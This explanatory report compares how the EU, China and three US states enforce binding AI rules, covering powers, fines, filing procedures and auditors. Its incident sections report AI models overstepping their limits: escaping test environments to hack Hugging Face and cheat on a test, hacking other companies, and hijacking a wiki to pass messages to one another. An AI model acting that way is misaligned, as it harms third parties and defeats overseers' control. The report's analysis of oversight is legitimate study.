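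## Case reports: binding rules in the EU, China and US states

The European Union, China and three American states already have the kind of law that Burnham did not announce. Once such a law passes, someone has to check what the companies do. The EU relies on its own officials and on experts it appoints. In China, companies test their own services, and provincial and national officials then check the results. The American states rely on companies' own reports, and Illinois will add outside auditors in 2028.

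| | EU | China | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced | companies that offer generative AI to the public in China | large developers of frontier models |
| Who tests first | the developer | the company or a firm it hires | the developer |
| Who checks | the AI Office and experts it appoints | provincial, then national internet regulators | state offices, and auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
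| Permission needed before release | no | yes, in practice | no |

### What the EU can now demand

The EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the companies' duties began. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of increasing severity:

1. Officials can ask a company for documents, such as test reports or a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the request must give its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines.
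2. If the documents are not enough, or a panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, officials can evaluate the model themselves or appoint experts to do it.
3. If they find a breach or a serious risk, they can order the company to comply, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can offer commitments instead, which the European Commission can make binding.

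The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, it applies to a company that ignores a request for information as well as to one that breaks the main rules. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. If officials inspected every model, found 60% of defects and always imposed the maximum, the expected penalty would be €360 million. That would be well above the $200 million gain from hiding a defect in the earlier example, but a new regulator is unlikely to impose the maximum every time.

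*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets unusually strong rules on access. Officials can request access to a model's weights, the computers that run it, and the means to inspect and change its state while it runs. They can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use. They can also make the company switch off any logs that would record their tests, so that it cannot learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

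In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, provided there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. This is the closest the EU comes to licensing frontier models, but the Commission has to find evidence against the model before the release date, rather than wait for the developer to prove its case as a licensing authority can. A company also has to tell the Commission once it realises that a model it is building will fall into the most advanced group, so officials should know which releases to prepare for.

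A safety unit of about 40 people cannot make full use of this access on many models, so the outside experts matter. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a scientific panel of 60 and announces that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has filled the long-vacant post of lead scientific adviser. Because the Commission appoints the evaluators, a developer cannot pick a lenient one, as factories in Gujarat could. But before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people best able to test frontier models will have had such contracts, and Christoph points out that few independent evaluators are qualified. The regulation does not require the Commission to reject everyone with such ties, and the Commission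 will probably need that flexibility.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of the most advanced models extra questions, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Borak (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, lists the main subjects: how companies protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent outside testing, and how they monitor models after release.

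The office could handle the paperwork without much trouble. If two people spent a week on each of 30 replies, a unit of 40 would finish in a week and a half. Testing the same companies' models would occupy the whole unit for more than three months if each of the 30 evaluations took six people three weeks. This supports the advice of Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

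### The Hugging Face break-in

The office's powers took effect less than two weeks after news broke of the kind of incident they were meant to address. In July, OpenAI was testing two models, including its flagship, Sol, in a secure environment. Stan reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on the test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Google reported a similar incident with a Gemini model in September.

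No customer was using the models for these tests, which exposes a gap in the AI Act. The Act exempts "research, testing and development" on models that are not yet on the market, as MLex (2026) explains. The exemption is meant to support innovation and avoid undermining research (Recital 25). Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research or development before release. A developer could therefore argue that the duties to test a model, secure it and report accidents did not yet apply when the model escaped.

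The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that a provider's duties last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that experts have reached no clear consensus, because the Act regulates products and builds its duties around placing them on the market. The two views are easier to reconcile for a model that eventually goes on sale, since its developer's duties might then cover its whole life, than for a research model the company never intends to release.

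There are other ways to bring an escaped model under the Act, but none is certain to work. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for organised trials outside the laboratory, and a break-in hardly fits that description. If Sol was already available in Europe, OpenAI could hardly claim the exemption for it, though the other model might still be exempt. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A developer's duty to tell the regulator about a dangerous escape could therefore depend on which model escaped.

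The AI Office's strongest access rights are of little use for a model outside the Act, and such a model may be more capable than any on sale. More staff would not remove this limit, because it is a limit on the Office's legal authority.

### How Brussels found out

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post. He used the episode to call for the AI Office to be more active, Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the companies' incidents became public (Foo, 2026).

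The officials were in a better position than Benifei to know what the companies had told the Commission, although they had a reason to deny being surprised. Both accounts could be true if the companies told the Commission privately and members of parliament then read about it online. Even if the officials' account is true, they knew because the companies chose to tell them, which is a weak basis for oversight.

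The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the record so far is poor. In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, which had not filed a formal report. The law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, so OpenAI may have thought this one did not qualify.

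OpenAI did file a report about another case, in which its agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. Researchers outside the company revealed the case. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when it received the report. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether the reporting duty worked or the company filed only once the story was public.

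### Whether enforcement has been too slow

Critics began to complain before the powers took effect. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, said that Europe had answered the Hugging Face break-in with "silence". Researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers early, and Touzet warned that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. After the first information requests went out, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute wrote that such requests were a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

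The Commission responds that it had already been supervising these companies for a year. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical dialogues with companies "a first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers if dialogue is not sufficient. The Commission took a harder tone in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

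By October the office had decided that OpenAI and Anthropic had not volunteered enough about their incidents, and had sent them requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an investigation. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The August requests covered the same subjects, so she may have been describing those rather than a new round.

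It is too early to blame the Commission for not having fined anyone. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but its early cases produced no fines in the first year. Procedure alone could take 11 weeks before anyone drafts a decision, if a company has four weeks to answer a request, officials spend four weeks on an evaluation, and the company then gets the minimum of 21 days to respond to their findings. In that time, the best models' time horizons would grow by about 60% at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. The developer may also have replaced the model by then, as Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares. Pandit suggested that regulators could instead require restrictions, such as cutting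 a model's internet access, until the company has fixed the problem.

The criticism is more convincing on evaluations. The AI Office's most unusual power is to test a model with the same access as the developer's staff, but its publicly known steps by mid-October were dialogues and requests for documents. Until it carries out a full evaluation, outsiders cannot judge whether it is able to do one.

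A lack of capacity may not be the only reason for caution. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. At least for a while, outsiders will not be able to distinguish an office that holds back for fear of retaliation from one that lacks engineers.

### How China approves a chatbot

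China requires approval earlier than the EU does. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* with six other bodies in 2023. These rules require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any chatbot open to the public. A company that launches a public chatbot without filing risks an order to suspend the service.

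The procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The company works out whether it has to file. It does if the public in China will use the service. It does not if it uses the model only for research, for its own work or for customers abroad. An app that merely connects to a model that has already passed goes through a simpler registration.
2. The company, or a firm it hires, tests the training data, the model's answers and the safeguards. Since November 2025 the yardstick has been a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025.
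3. The company sends its assessment to the CAC's office in its province, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords, its user agreement and the instructions it gave the people who labelled its data.
4. Provincial officials review the documents and put their own questions to the model. They can send the company back to make changes.
5. The national CAC reviews the case. If it is satisfied, it issues a filing number, which the company must display, and adds the service to a public list.

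In China, companies do most of the testing, but officials repeat some of it. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) were putting batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba, many about politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping.

The national standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard's predecessor, a 2024 technical document, set numerical minimums for testing.

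| What the tester samples | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 answers | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

The last test sensibly stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. But averages are a poor way to detect a rare and serious danger. The 2024 document required at least 2,000 questions in the full set and as few as 50 on some risks. If a model failed all 50 questions on one risk and answered the other 1,950 perfectly, about 97.5% of its answers in a random sample would be acceptable, well above the pass mark. Officials might notice the pattern and object, but the pass mark alone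 would not require them to.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, and more than 700 had by the end of 2025. China approved more than one a day in 2025, whereas UK AISI tested about 15 models a year in its first two years. This comparison overstates China's capacity, because many of the services are specialised products, and asking a chatbot a thousand questions takes far less expertise than finding out whether it can break into a network. Still, very few governments could run any kind of check on this scale. China has this ability, a form of infrastructural power in Mann's sense, because companies bear most of the cost, the tests are simple enough for provincial offices to repeat, and the CAC had years of experience in controlling online content.

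The filing system amounts to licensing for public services, mainly for their content, and not for frontier models with dangerous capabilities. A developer can train a model and use it internally without filing, so an accident like the one at Hugging Face could happen before the CAC had a file on the model. The 31 risks also concern what a model writes more than what it can do, so the sampling tests would not have measured Kimi K3's hacking ability.

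Chinese officials know about these dangers. In September 2025 a standards committee under the CAC's direction published the second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance, not a condition for filing. Chinese agencies may also test for dangerous capabilities in secret, so the filing rules are better evidence of what China requires from companies than of what its government can do. China already has the legal authority and the offices to add such a test to the filing procedure. It would still need people who can run the test, and few provincial internet regulators are likely to have them.

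### What California and New York ask companies to report

American states have no equivalent of the CAC's network of offices, and their laws require much less of officials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Huxiu notes that the total includes later retraining, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new model.

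They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. California goes further here than the EU, where the legal status of unreleased models is still disputed. But a summary covers only what the company decided to assess, and the law gives the office no right to test the model.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, since loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A model that deceives its developer to escape its controls can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.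 Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

Johnston's group had already tried to use the California law. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the group had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Because each company writes its own standard, a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. The attorney general, who enforces the law, would need advisers who could determine what the safeguards should have been.

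New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires much the same documents, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it has examiners experienced in questioning companies about their records. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly prepares for disasters such as fires and earthquakes. It may respond well to an AI emergency, but it has less reason to employ people who can find a weak argument in a safety report. Neither office began with staff who test frontier models.

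The fines are too small to compensate for weak inspection. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine, even if certain, would not deter a developer that could gain $200 million by hiding a defect. The laws will have to work mainly through embarrassment, lawsuits and employees who speak up, whom SB 53 protects from retaliation. This makes it more important that someone competent reads what the companies publish.

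### Illinois and the supply of auditors

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027 and requires large frontier developers to have an annual audit from 2028 by independent auditors outside government. Huxiu describes this as an indirect way of controlling development, because the main disclosure duties still begin when a company deploys a model.

An annual audit could correct the main weakness of the other two laws, because an auditor with access to the records can tell whether a company's public report leaves out anything important. Illinois would not need a team of AI engineers, but it would need a few people who can recognise a poor audit. Even with 24 engineers and decades of practice, the FAA struggled to supervise Boeing's own inspectors. The Gujarat trial also suggests that rules on independence may not keep auditors honest if developers choose and pay them,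 as companies usually do.

Whether there are enough auditors depends on what Illinois accepts as an audit. Large accounting firms have thousands of people who can compare records with a written policy. Far fewer people can judge whether a company's test for biological risk was sound, or repeat it. If eight developers are covered and each annual audit takes six specialists three months, the audits would require 12 person-years of work a year. A few specialist organisations could probably manage that if the audits were spread evenly over the year. If all eight fell in the same quarter, they would require 48 specialists at once, more than the AI Office has in its entire safety unit.

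A reasonable compromise would be for accounting firms to check the records and hire specialists for the technical parts. Auditors also have more than a year to prepare, but the models they will audit do not exist yet.

UK AISI, CAISSI, the AI Office and the developers also want to hire these specialists, and work done under one jurisdiction's rules can count against an expert under another's. An expert who audits a developer for Illinois in 2028 will have a recent contract with that developer, and the European Commission must weigh that contract against appointing the expert to evaluate the developer's models.
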